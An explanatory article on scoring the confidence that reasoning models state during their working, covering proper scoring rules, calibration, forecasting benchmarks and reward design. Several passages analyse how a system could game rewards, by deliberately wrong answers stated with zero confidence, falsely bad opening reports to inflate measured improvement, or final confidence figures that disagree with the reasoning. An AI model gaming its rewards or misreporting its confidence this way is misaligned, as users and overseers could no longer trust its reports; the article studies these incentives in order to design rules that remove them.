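# Scoring AI systems' stated beliefs that change during reasoning

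## Probabilities that move while a system thinks

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. Many can also state how sure they are as a probability. If a researcher asks for that probability before the working starts, halfway through and at the end, the three numbers may well differ, even though nobody has given the model new information in between. Weather forecasters have had a good way to score a single probability since 1950. A probability that changes during reasoning is harder to score, and reasonable methods give conflicting results.

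A *report* is a probability that the system states, or that a researcher makes it state, at one point in its reasoning, called a *checkpoint*. A *trace* is the sequence of reports on one question, from before the reasoning starts to its end.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, recorded a trace that shows the problem. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-32B a history question whose correct answer is Cleisthenes, the Athenian reformer, then stopped its reasoning at successive points and collected an answer and a confidence each time. The answer was always Cleisthenes, but the confidence changed. It rose when the model added that Cleisthenes had created the council of 500, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, rose again once the model had dismissed Pericles, and peaked after a last check for mixed-up details.

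Accuracy, the share of questions a system gets right, doesn't measure these changes. The answer was right throughout, so every checkpoint gets full marks. Accuracy also misses differences in confidence across many questions. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, R1-Distill got 72.7% right and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model that does no extended reasoning, got 71.8%. But the Instruct model reported either 85% or 95% confidence on more than four questions in five, while R1-Distill's reports were more spread out and, above 60%, came close to the share of answers that were right. This makes R1-Distill much more useful for deciding which answers to double-check.

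### Scoring one probability

The Brier score for a single report is (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A report of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

The score goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He worked at the US Weather Bureau, and what bothered him was gaming: a forecaster may find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. (His version adds up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out at exactly double the modern yes/no version.)

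The other common choice is the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Higher is better here, with a maximum of zero. The two scores mostly agree on ordinary forecasts but differ on extreme ones. Suppose an event happens after a forecaster gave it a probability of 0.01. If the forecaster had said 0.001 instead, the Brier score would have risen only from 0.980 to 0.998, but the log score would have fallen from −4.6 to −6.9. A forecast of zero for an event that then happens scores minus infinity.

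Scoring rules use squares or logarithms because simply paying a forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened would reward her for exaggerating. Neyman (2024) gives an example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. A forecaster believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 0.7, cloudy with 0.2 and rainy with 0.1. If she reports these probabilities, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, it rises to 0.7.

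For a yes/no event the absolute gap, |r − y|, has the same fault. Let p be what the forecaster really believes. Her expected absolute gap is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r.

That is a straight line in r, so its lowest point is at r = 1 when p is above one half and at r = 0 when p is below one half. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, sets this as an exercise. With p = 0.7, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.42 and a false claim of certainty has an expected loss of 0.30.

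Now square the gap. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't contain r, so the forecaster can't change it. The term (r − p)² is zero when r = p and positive everywhere else, so the honest report is the single best one. With p = 0.7, the average penalty is now 0.21 for the honest report and still 0.30 for the false claim of certainty. The expected log score, p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), peaks where p/r = (1 − p)/(1 − r), which again means r = p.

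A rule with this property is a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the forecast she believes, and strictly proper if only that forecast achieves it. Strictness matters because a rule that gives every forecast a score of zero is also proper, as Neyman points out, but gives forecasters no reason to be honest. Gneiting and Raftery's influential version treats higher scores as better, while most of the more recent literature treats lower scores as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

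The term (r − p)² is the expected loss in score from reporting r while believing p. Neyman notes that it is also the expected gain from new information that moves a forecaster from r to p. For example, someone who starts at 0.5 and learns enough to reach a well-founded 0.9 can expect to gain 0.16. This calculation assumes that the new belief is right, which is in doubt when a system has only kept thinking.

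The proof also takes the event for granted. The forecaster has some belief about rain, and nothing she says will make it rain.

### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster can get a bad Brier score through poor calibration or poor resolution. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. For example, when a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% turn out true. *Resolution* is how well the stated probabilities separate true claims from false ones.

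Suppose three forecasters assign probabilities to the same ten claims, five of which are true. The first gives every claim 0.5. The second gives 0.8 to five claims, four of them true, and 0.2 to the other five, one of them true. The third divides the claims the same way but gives 1 instead of 0.8 and 0 instead of 0.2.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
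| Constant (0.5 always) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Graded (0.8 or 0.2) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| All-or-nothing (1 or 0) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus a term for how uncertain the outcomes were. That last term is 0.25 for every forecaster because half the claims were true. The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling true claims from false ones. The all-or-nothing forecaster tells them apart as well as the graded one does, but its overconfidence adds 0.04 to its Brier score.

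Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* does the same calculation for 64 forecasts that take the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The Brier score is 0.199, which decomposes into a calibration error of 0.012, a resolution of 0.061 and an uncertainty of 0.249. Rescaling the forecasts would therefore improve the score only slightly, because nearly all of it comes from the forecaster's inability to tell which events will happen.

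Research on language models often uses measures that capture only one half of this. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the reports into bins and averages the gap between stated confidence and actual success in each bin. Our constant forecaster gets a perfect zero on it, and *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about a model that predicts its average accuracy for every question. AUROC, the other common measure, is the chance that a randomly picked true claim received a higher report than a randomly picked false one, with ties counting half. The constant forecaster gets 0.5, the same as random guessing. The graded and all-or-nothing forecasters both get 0.8, because AUROC depends only on the order of the reports. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) objects to AUROC for that reason, since a decision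 to hand a task over to a human depends on the actual probability and not just the ranking.

Brier wrote as early as 1950 that a good match between forecasts and frequencies was not enough to show that the forecasts were useful, and that it also mattered how often the forecaster gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. In his worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. Forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, where lower is better, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19.

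A model can also have a better Brier score than another while answering fewer questions correctly. On NonambigQA, another set of factual questions, Yoon and colleagues found that the reasoning model GLM-Z1-0414 got 57% right, against 64% for its non-reasoning relative GLM-4-0414. But the reasoning model had the better Brier score, 0.251 against 0.269, because its stated confidence matched its correctness more closely.

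### Two systems, three reports each

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, estimate the probability that a particular bill will become law by 1 March. The wording of the question stays fixed, and neither system has access to the news. Each reports its probability at three checkpoints while it thinks, and the bill does become law by the deadline.

| Checkpoint | A's report | A's Brier score | B's report | B's Brier score |
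|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Halfway | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| End | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

The log scores put them in the same order at each checkpoint: −0.69, −0.51 and −0.11 for A, and −0.22 throughout for B.

It is unclear which system is better. A finished closer to the truth, but anyone who had to act before the end was better off with B. Thinking apparently improved A's forecast and not B's, although B had less room to improve. B may have seen at once what A took three checkpoints to see, or it may give 0.80 for every question. A may have reasoned its way to a sound conclusion, or it may have grown more confident without good reason. If the bill had failed, A's scores would have worsened as it thought, from 0.25 to 0.36 to 0.81, while B's would have stayed at 0.64.

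Asking more questions would reduce the effect of luck. With a thousand bills, we could check whether A's 0.90 forecasts come true nine times in ten. But we still wouldn't know which of A's three numbers should count, or whether to credit or distrust the climb from 0.50 to 0.90.

The rain forecaster of 1950 knew what the event was, when the forecast was due and that she would give one number. A reasoning system may start with none of this settled. It may not yet have chosen the answer or the claims it will end with. It may also decide when to stop, and therefore how many probabilities it reports, and a system that continues until its confidence is high will naturally report high confidence at the end. Its reported probabilities may rise, fluctuate or stay the same, and an observer may or may not be able to predict the direction beforehand. If the system is an ideal Bayesian, which updates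 by the rules of probability, the observer can't predict the direction, which is called the martingale property.

### What the probability is about

The bill is a *fixed event*, meaning a proposition whose wording and truth conditions are set before the reasoning starts. A's 0.50 and 0.90 are both probabilities of that proposition, and only one can be closer to the truth.

In another case, a system facing a geometry problem reports how likely it is to get the problem right. Before the system has chosen an answer, the proposition that its eventual answer will be correct is an *own-answer target*. Finlay and colleagues distinguish two probabilities that the system could be reporting. Before reasoning, it should report the chance that it solves the problem, taken over all the attempts it might make, and after reasoning, the chance that this particular answer is right, given the working that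 led to it.

If the system would succeed on six attempts out of eight, it should report 0.75 at the start. It might then end on 0.95 in an attempt that goes smoothly and on 0.20 in one that goes badly. Both may be good reports, and neither corrects a mistake in the first. A trace that moves from 0.75 to 0.95 would look just like an improving forecast of a bill, but here the probability rose because the attempt went well, not because the system corrected an error.

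### Where the reports come from

The simplest way to get a report is to ask for it in words or figures. Yoon and colleagues had their models pick one of ten bands, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". But a system can state more than one number in a single response. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) counts how often a confidence figure inside the working differs from the final one by more than 20 points. This happened in 42 of the 7,818 responses from the original Qwen3-14B that contained such a figure (0.5%), and in 2,279 of 8,126 (28%) after training that adjusts only the final score. In a typical case, the working ended on "maybe around 60%" and the system then stated 20. The training had changed the final number without changing the working to match, so for this system it matters which number is scored.

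Few systems state their confidence at regular intervals unprompted, so researchers often force an estimate by cutting the reasoning short. For their measurements over whole datasets, Yoon and colleagues kept the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of each chain of reasoning, and made the model answer from each point. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) instead inserts a sentence written as if the model had thought of it, which begins with "Wait" and goes on to estimate its confidence in the partial solution. In one variant, this sentence is inserted halfway through the reasoning. Forced reports give evenly spaced estimates, but a system interrupted mid-argument may not give the number it would have given if it had paused on its own.

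A third source is the probability a language model assigns to every possible next word or symbol. If a question has a short list of possible answers, a researcher can read off the probability of each one. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) does this after every step of the reasoning. *STEP* (2026) does it with a finished text by cutting it off at progressively later points, which takes only one pass through the model per step and no new writing. The resulting traces often follow the probability of the answer the model eventually gave, which nobody knew at the start. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) plots such a trace for a model that answers mathematical questions about pictures. The probability of the eventual answer grew at about the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong, so a rising line may show little more than the model approaching its own conclusion.

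Finally, a second model can read the reasoning and judge how confident it sounds. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Martingale Score* because they did not trust models' self-reported scores or token probabilities to reflect their degree of belief. Their judge scores each stage of the reasoning from 0 to 1 for *expressed* belief, meaning the confidence a reader would pick up from the text. They leave open whether a language model has beliefs in any fuller sense. They also checked that different judges gave consistent results, though several judges could still share a misreading.

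### Thinking is not evidence

A system's reported probability can change because the system received new information or because it thought more about what it already had. If A had run a search halfway through and found that the bill had cleared committee, a jump from 0.60 to 0.90 would need no special explanation. The two kinds of change are easy to confuse. He and colleagues call the start of a model's output its prior belief and the end its posterior belief, whether the model only reasoned in between or encountered outside evidence. Raghu and colleagues study agents that call tools and observe the results, so the agents can receive new information as they work.

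A system's probabilities can also change through thinking alone, without new evidence. Suppose a system is asked whether 8,051 is prime. The number doesn't end in an even digit or a 5, and a little over a quarter of such numbers near that size are prime, so 0.28 is a sensible first report. After a minute's work, the system finds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, and its report should fall to zero. An ideal reasoner who sees every consequence of what it knows would have reported zero at once. Real systems have logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about things that follow from what they know but that they haven't worked out, so their reports can reasonably change as they think.

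Neither A nor B received new information, so the change in A came from reasoning. There are at least five views on how to score such changes. One is that only the final report should count, since that is the one the user receives. Another is that the system should get credit for how much its final report improves on its first. A third is that every report should count, because someone might have relied on any of them. A fourth is that scorers should ignore the outcome and check many reasoning traces for changes that an observer could have predicted. The fifth is that reports should be judged by how good they are for a system with limited time to compute, rather than against an ideal reasoner.

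## Scoring the final report, or its improvement on the first

The simplest way to score a trace is to use only its last number. That gives A a Brier score of 0.01 and B 0.04, so A did better.

The main argument for this rule is that people act on the final report. Someone preparing for the new law reads A's 0.90, and A's earlier 0.50 can't mislead her if she never sees it. The earlier numbers are also part of A's working, and a system that writes "maybe 50%" halfway through its reasoning isn't yet asserting anything.

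Scoring the reasoning could also make it worse. A trainer who penalised the dip in the Cleisthenes trace would teach the model not to consider Pericles, even though Pericles will be the right answer to some other question.

### Training on the final report

Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and the trainer rewards each attempt, typically with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets no more than a confident mistake. This encourages guessing and gives the model no incentive to state its confidence honestly.

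Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term to this reward. The model reasons, gives an answer and then states a confidence q. Its reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 0.9 confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 0.9 confidence and −0.04 at 0.2. Nothing the model wrote before the answer affects the reward.

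The obvious worry is that the model will cheat by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with a confidence of zero, which gets a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The squared gap is zero when q = p, so an honest report is best whichever answer the model gives. The expected score is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average, and a deliberately wrong one scores zero.

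The log score would not work here, even though it is strictly proper. If a log term replaced the Brier term, an honest model with a 60% chance of being right would expect a score of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is worse than the zero it gets for being wrong on purpose. Its expected score is above zero only when its chance of being right is more than about 65%.

 

The problem arises because the log score has no lower limit. Damani and colleagues show that a bounded proper scoring rule avoids this problem if the reward for a correct answer is large enough.

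They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. In two thirds of the examples, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so that it would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA Brier score | HotpotQA ECE | Brier score on other datasets |
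|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right/wrong reward, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. With the ordinary reward, the model's AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and the Brier term raised it to 0.69. The second model did almost as well on HotpotQA, so the new reward's advantage is clearest on unfamiliar questions. On those, training with the ordinary reward had made the model's Brier score worse.

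The new reward came with a prompt that asked the model to analyse its own uncertainty, and either could have caused the improvement, so Damani and colleagues tested them separately. Adding the analysis to the ordinarily trained model reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Still, that model's calibration error on the other datasets was 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

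In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the same reward with the brackets multiplied out, which gives 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. Their results were in the same direction. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

### How ForecastBench scores a submission

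Forecasting benchmarks also score only the final number. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, publishes 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction platforms, and software generates the other half from data series such as inflation rates and sports records. *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, explains that teams download the questions at midnight and have until the end of the day to upload their forecasts. They can use any method based on language models. The scorers never see a reasoning trace, so they treat a forecast that took one second the same as an average of a hundred long runs.

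The benchmark adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty, because entrants who join at different times answer different questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger introduced this method in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula, which subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty from the Brier score and adds the average difficulty. A forecaster can't change the difficulty by reporting a different number, so the adjustment preserves the incentive to be honest.

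Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown the result as a Brier Index, equal to (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. A forecaster who always says 50% gets an index of 50, and one with perfect foresight gets 100. Scored on the bill alone, A would get 90 and B would get 80.

In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first claimed that this index was strictly proper, then withdrew the claim after two readers objected. On a single question, the square root turns the Brier score into the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The problem shrinks as the number of questions grows, and with ten independent questions the best report is very close to the honest one. ForecastBench takes the square root only after averaging, so the index ranks entrants exactly as the Brier score does.

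*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) also scores one probability per question and converts it to a Brier Index. To avoid waiting for outcomes, it uses questions that have already resolved and restricts the system to information published before a chosen date.

### Stopping early and spending more

A final score doesn't tell a user what she would have got by stopping the system early, when B was still ahead of A.

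Training on the final report alone can also make earlier confidence figures less reliable. After this training, the figures in Qwen3-14B's reasoning often disagreed with its final report. Supporters of final-report scoring can accept this because they never treated the reasoning as a report. The disagreement still matters to anyone who interrupts the system and relies on the last figure it wrote.

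Another objection is that systems may use very different amounts of computation. On ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard, entrants can add tools, extra training or averages over several models, and one that uses a thousand times the computation for a tiny improvement still moves up the ranking. A second leaderboard, Baseline, admits only models without these additions, though some models will still reason for longer than others. According to *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous forum author Dominus (2026), the institute plans to retire Baseline.

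A tester can meet both objections by giving every system the same budget, scoring its final report, and then repeating the test with larger budgets. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) does the first part, limiting each system with tools to 120 rounds of tool use and 400 calls per forecast. But one limit gives only one comparison. If A and B's three checkpoints had been separate budgets, B would have been ahead at the first two and A at the third.

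Separate budgets have an advantage over interrupting a single run, because a system that knows its limit can plan to reach its final estimate within it. But they cost more, since the tester has to run every question several times. Equal budgets may also differ in cost, because a thousand words of reasoning cost more from a large model than from a small one. The tester still has to either let the user choose a budget or combine the results, which amounts to a weighted score over several reports.

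### Paying for improvement

Another view is that a system should get credit for how much its thinking improved its first report. System A cut its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.01, an improvement of 0.24. System B started and finished at 0.04, so it would get no credit.

The economist Robin Hanson designed a rule of this kind, the market scoring rule, for groups of forecasters. As Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) describe it in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, the market holds one current report, which anyone can replace. When the outcome is known, each person receives the score of her new report minus the score of the report she replaced. With Brier scores, the new score is subtracted from the old one instead, because lower is better.

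Suppose the market on the bill opens at 0.50. Ann moves it to 0.60, and Ben then moves it to 0.90. If the bill becomes law, Ann receives 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 and Ben receives 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15. If it fails, Ann owes 0.11 and Ben owes 0.45.

When we add up the payments, every score between the first and the last cancels. Writing b₀ for the Brier score of the opening report and b₁ to bₙ for the scores of the reports that follow, we get

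(b₀ − b₁) + (b₁ − b₂) + … + (bₙ₋₁ − bₙ) = b₀ − bₙ.

This is a telescoping sum, so Ann and Ben together receive 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. A sponsor who opens the market at 0.50 can therefore never owe more than 0.25, however many people take part. The sponsor also doesn't pay twice for the same information, so if Carol arrives after Ben and agrees with 0.90, she receives nothing.

The rule encourages honesty because Ben can't change Ann's report. The score he has to beat is already fixed when he reports, and subtracting a fixed number from a proper score leaves it proper, so he maximises his expected payment by reporting what he believes. The argument is weaker if Ann gets a second turn, because she might move the market the wrong way in the hope that Ben follows, then profit by correcting it.

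### When one system makes every report

A system scored on improvement receives its final report's score minus its first report's score. Because it makes both reports, it can gain by making the first one worse.

Suppose the system's true first belief is 0.5. An honest first report has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A first report of 0 or 1 has an expected score of 0.5, because it will be completely right half the time and completely wrong the other half. The false report therefore adds 0.25 to the expected gain, and the system can still give its honest forecast at the end.

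More generally, if the system believes p and first reports r, its expected gain is

(r − p)² + p(1 − p) − (expected final Brier score).

This is the usual Brier calculation with the sign reversed, so the system maximizes its expected gain by setting r as far from p as possible. If B believes 0.80 from the start, its best first report is 0, which adds 0.64 to its expected gain. When the bill passes, B's gain is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, four times A's, although B has learned nothing and its final forecast is still 0.80.

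A system can do this without planning to. If a trainer rewards gains, runs that happen to start with a bad first report will get more reward, so training will make bad first reports more common. Random error in the first report also raises the average gain, even without training. If the first report misses the system's real belief by 0.2, equally often in either direction, the system's average gain rises by 0.04.

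An honest system can also score lower on improvement because its first forecast was good. B's first Brier score was 0.04, so even a perfect final forecast would have improved it by only 0.04. A could have improved by six times as much.

### A baseline the system does not control

In Hanson's market, the sponsor chooses the opening report. A scorer can fix the problem similarly by measuring improvement over a number that the system can't influence, such as a market price, a historical frequency or 0.5. The table shows scores for A and B based on their final reports, their improvement over their own first reports, and their improvement over 0.5. The last row adds a version of B that opens with a false report of 0.

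| System | Final Brier score | Gain on own first report | Gain on a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B, opening with a false 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.21 |

With an outside baseline, the false opening adds nothing to the score. But A's lead over B is now 0.03, the same as the difference between their final scores. A baseline of 0.7 would give A a gain of 0.08 and B a gain of 0.05, again 0.03 apart. For systems that answer the same questions, subtracting an outside baseline can't change the ranking or the incentives. It does make a score of zero mean that a system did no better than the baseline, and it helps when systems answer different questions.

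ForecastBench already does this for its questions from prediction platforms. The benchmark shows entrants a market price for each of these questions, and some models repeat it. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices in its prompt. A model that copies a good price gets a good Brier score without adding any information of its own.

On the Tournament leaderboard, the difficulty of such a question is the market price's Brier score. Dominus points out that the adjusted score therefore measures improvement on the market. Of the 527 entrants that Dominus tested in August 2026, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, came close to beating the market demonstrably,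 with a Brier score of 0.0830 on 57 questions against the market's 0.1003.

The choice of baseline changes what a result means. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared the best systems with human experts. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected that the human forecasts were two years old. Dominus's comparison with the market price tests something different, so both findings could be correct.

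An outside baseline also brings its own errors into the score. Dominus found that the average entrant did best relative to the market on questions where the market was least certain, so the mix of questions affects the gain. The baseline can also be unfair. ForecastBench subtracts the score of the market price on the day forecasts are due, but the price in the prompt is ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077. An entrant that copies the price in the prompt therefore scores slightly below zero.

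### Rewarding single steps

A trainer can apply the same subtraction to individual steps of reasoning. The trainer usually knows the correct answer, so after each step she can estimate how likely the model is to give it, either from the model's word probabilities or by letting it finish many times from that point. She then rewards each step by the change in this probability. If the probability of the correct answer goes from 0.2 to 0.5, down to 0.4 and up to 0.9, the three steps get rewards of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5.

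The intermediate terms cancel again, so the step rewards sum to 0.7. Unlike a single reward at the end, they show which step helped. If the trainer uses the logarithm of the probability instead, each step's reward equals what Hanson's rule would pay a forecaster under the log score.

The trainer has to penalize falls in probability as well as reward rises, or the model could drop from 0.5 to 0.2, climb back, and earn a reward of 0.3 for no net progress. She also has to track the probability of the correct answer, because the probability of whichever answer the model is heading towards tends to rise whether or not that answer is correct. Training could lower the starting probability, as it could a first report, to increase the measured improvement. Taking the starting probability from a frozen copy of the model prevents this. Even then, the scheme rewards progress towards the correct answer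 and gives the model no reason to state its confidence honestly.

Guo and colleagues instead trained a model to write a marker during reasoning whenever it was unsure of a step. They argue that one confidence score at the end comes too late, because it can't show which step went wrong and the model has already committed to its answer. A right answer earns 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earns −2 without the marker and 0 with it.

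These scores make the marker a crude probability report. If the model has a chance q of being right and the marker doesn't affect that chance, its expected score is 3.5q with the marker and 7q − 2 without it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected score when q is below 4/7, or about 57%. After training, average accuracy across six datasets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, and the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Another program can respond to the marker by looking up the missing fact while the model is still working.

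### Paying for further thought

Scoring the final report already encourages a system to think, which supporters might give as a reason for scoring the gain. Suppose a system gives 8,051 a 0.28 chance of being prime. If it stops there, its expected Brier score is 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.20. Finding out for certain would reduce that to zero, so the system should work out the answer if the 0.20 improvement outweighs the effort. Subtracting the score of its first report wouldn't make the extra thought any more valuable.

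How much effort a score encourages depends on how much is at stake. Suppose a forecaster must predict whether a bent coin will land heads tomorrow. She starts out thinking every possible bias is equally likely, and today she can make practice flips, each with a penalty of 0.012 Brier points. With no flips, she says 0.5 and expects a score of 0.25. One flip reduces her expected score to 0.222 and a second to 0.208, and each reduction is larger than the penalty. A third would reduce it by at most 0.010, so she stops after two.

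If we double the stakes, the third flip is worth at least 0.015, so she makes it. She makes a fourth only if the first three were mixed. After three heads in a row, another flip is unlikely to change her forecast enough to be worth making.

Doubling the stakes can get more effort from a forecaster, and so can choosing a different proper rule, because proper rules differ in how precise a belief they encourage the forecaster to form. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies the coin problem, derives a way to compare rules on this measure, and finds the best one. A trainer who penalizes a reasoning system for every word it writes faces a similar choice, because the rule and the penalty together determine when the system gains by stopping.

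This approach still uses one report and one score. Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, ask whether a sponsor could get more effort from a forecaster by collecting reports along the way. In their model, the forecaster spends effort over several periods looking for a clue, such as a warning sign in a company's accounts, and the sponsor sees neither the effort nor the clue. A reward that motivates her at one level of belief may not motivate her at another. If she already thinks the company is sound and the contract pays well for saying so, she may as well stop looking.

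Raising the reward over time doesn't solve this, because she could do nothing at first and then lie about what she had found. Li and Libgober prove that asking for one final report gets as much effort from her as any other arrangement in three cases: when she learns nothing from failing to find a clue, when a clue settles the question, and when every possible clue supports the same answer. The search for a factor of 8,051 fits the second case, because finding 83 settles the question.

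The bill is more like situations outside these cases. A system may find indecisive considerations on either side, and its belief may drift while it finds nothing. Li and Libgober show that, under some conditions of this kind and if the search is long enough, a sponsor can get more effort with rewards that depend on when the reports arrive. Their forecaster works in private, but a trainer can count the words a reasoning system writes and read its working, so the result may matter less for AI systems than for human consultants.

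## Scoring every report along the way

A user who stops a system halfway gets its report from that point. A supervisor may overrule an agent mid-task because its confidence has dropped, and a support program may pass a customer to a human whenever the reported chance of success falls below 30%. All three rely on a number from a system that hasn't finished. On this view, every report should be calibrated, so the scorer should score all of them.

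The simplest way to score every report is to average the Brier scores. A's scores on the bill were 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.14. B's average is 0.04, so B wins, although A won on the final report.

### How forecasting tournaments score updates

Human forecasting tournaments have long worked this way, because their questions stay open for weeks or months and people change their minds. GJ Open is a public forecasting site that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a research project on crowd forecasting. According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023), it calculates a Brier score for each day a forecaster has a forecast in place, then averages the daily scores. A forecast stays in place until the forecaster replaces it. Forecasters can't withdraw a forecast, because they would otherwise do so whenever they expected a bad score.

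Metaculus, another public site, uses a log score rescaled so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100. Its *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a question that is open for five days and resolves yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, says 40% on the second and 70% on the third, keeps that forecast on the fourth, and says 80% on the fifth. Her daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, for an average of 27.

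Metaculus averages scores over time to reward updating, because it wants readers to find an accurate forecast whenever they look. It acknowledges a drawback, which is that forecasters who forget to update may score poorly because they lack time rather than judgement. It has therefore considered leaderboards that would use only the forecast standing at one moment, such as a tenth of the way through a question's lifetime. This is mostly not a problem for AI systems, because a researcher can force a new report at every checkpoint.

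### A proper score for the whole trace

Raghu and colleagues turned this practice into a general rule for AI agents, which they call the Trajectory Proper Score. The scorer picks a strictly proper scoring rule and gives each checkpoint a positive weight in advance, with the weights adding up to 1. The score of the trace is the weighted sum

w₁S(r₁, y) + w₂S(r₂, y) + … + wₙS(rₙ, y),

where r₁ to rₙ are the reports, y is the outcome and S is the score of a single report. Raghu and colleagues apply the rule to an agent's forecasts of its own success, but it works the same way for a fixed event like the bill.

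Scoring only the final report gives every earlier report a weight of zero, so the system can put any number in those reports. Scoring improvement gives the first report a weight of −1, so the system could gain by making that report worse.

With positive weights, honest reporting at every checkpoint is the only best policy. To prove this for the Brier score, let p₁ to pₙ be what the system believes at each checkpoint. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the expected total is the weighted sum of the expected scores at the separate checkpoints. At checkpoint t, the expected score is (rₜ − pₜ)² + pₜ(1 − pₜ), just as for a single forecast, and the report affects only the first term. Misreporting therefore adds

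w₁(r₁ − p₁)² + w₂(r₂ − p₂)² + … + wₙ(rₙ − pₙ)²

to the expected penalty, averaged over the ways the reasoning might go. No term can be negative, so a false report at one checkpoint can't earn anything back at another. The sum is zero only if every report matches the belief behind it.

All the reports concern one outcome, and each usually resembles the one before, so scoring them all in a sense counts the same thing several times. This makes the score noisier than one built from the same number of separate events. If the bill fails, for example, all three of B's reports score badly. But the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the quantities are related, so the dependence doesn't change which report is best.

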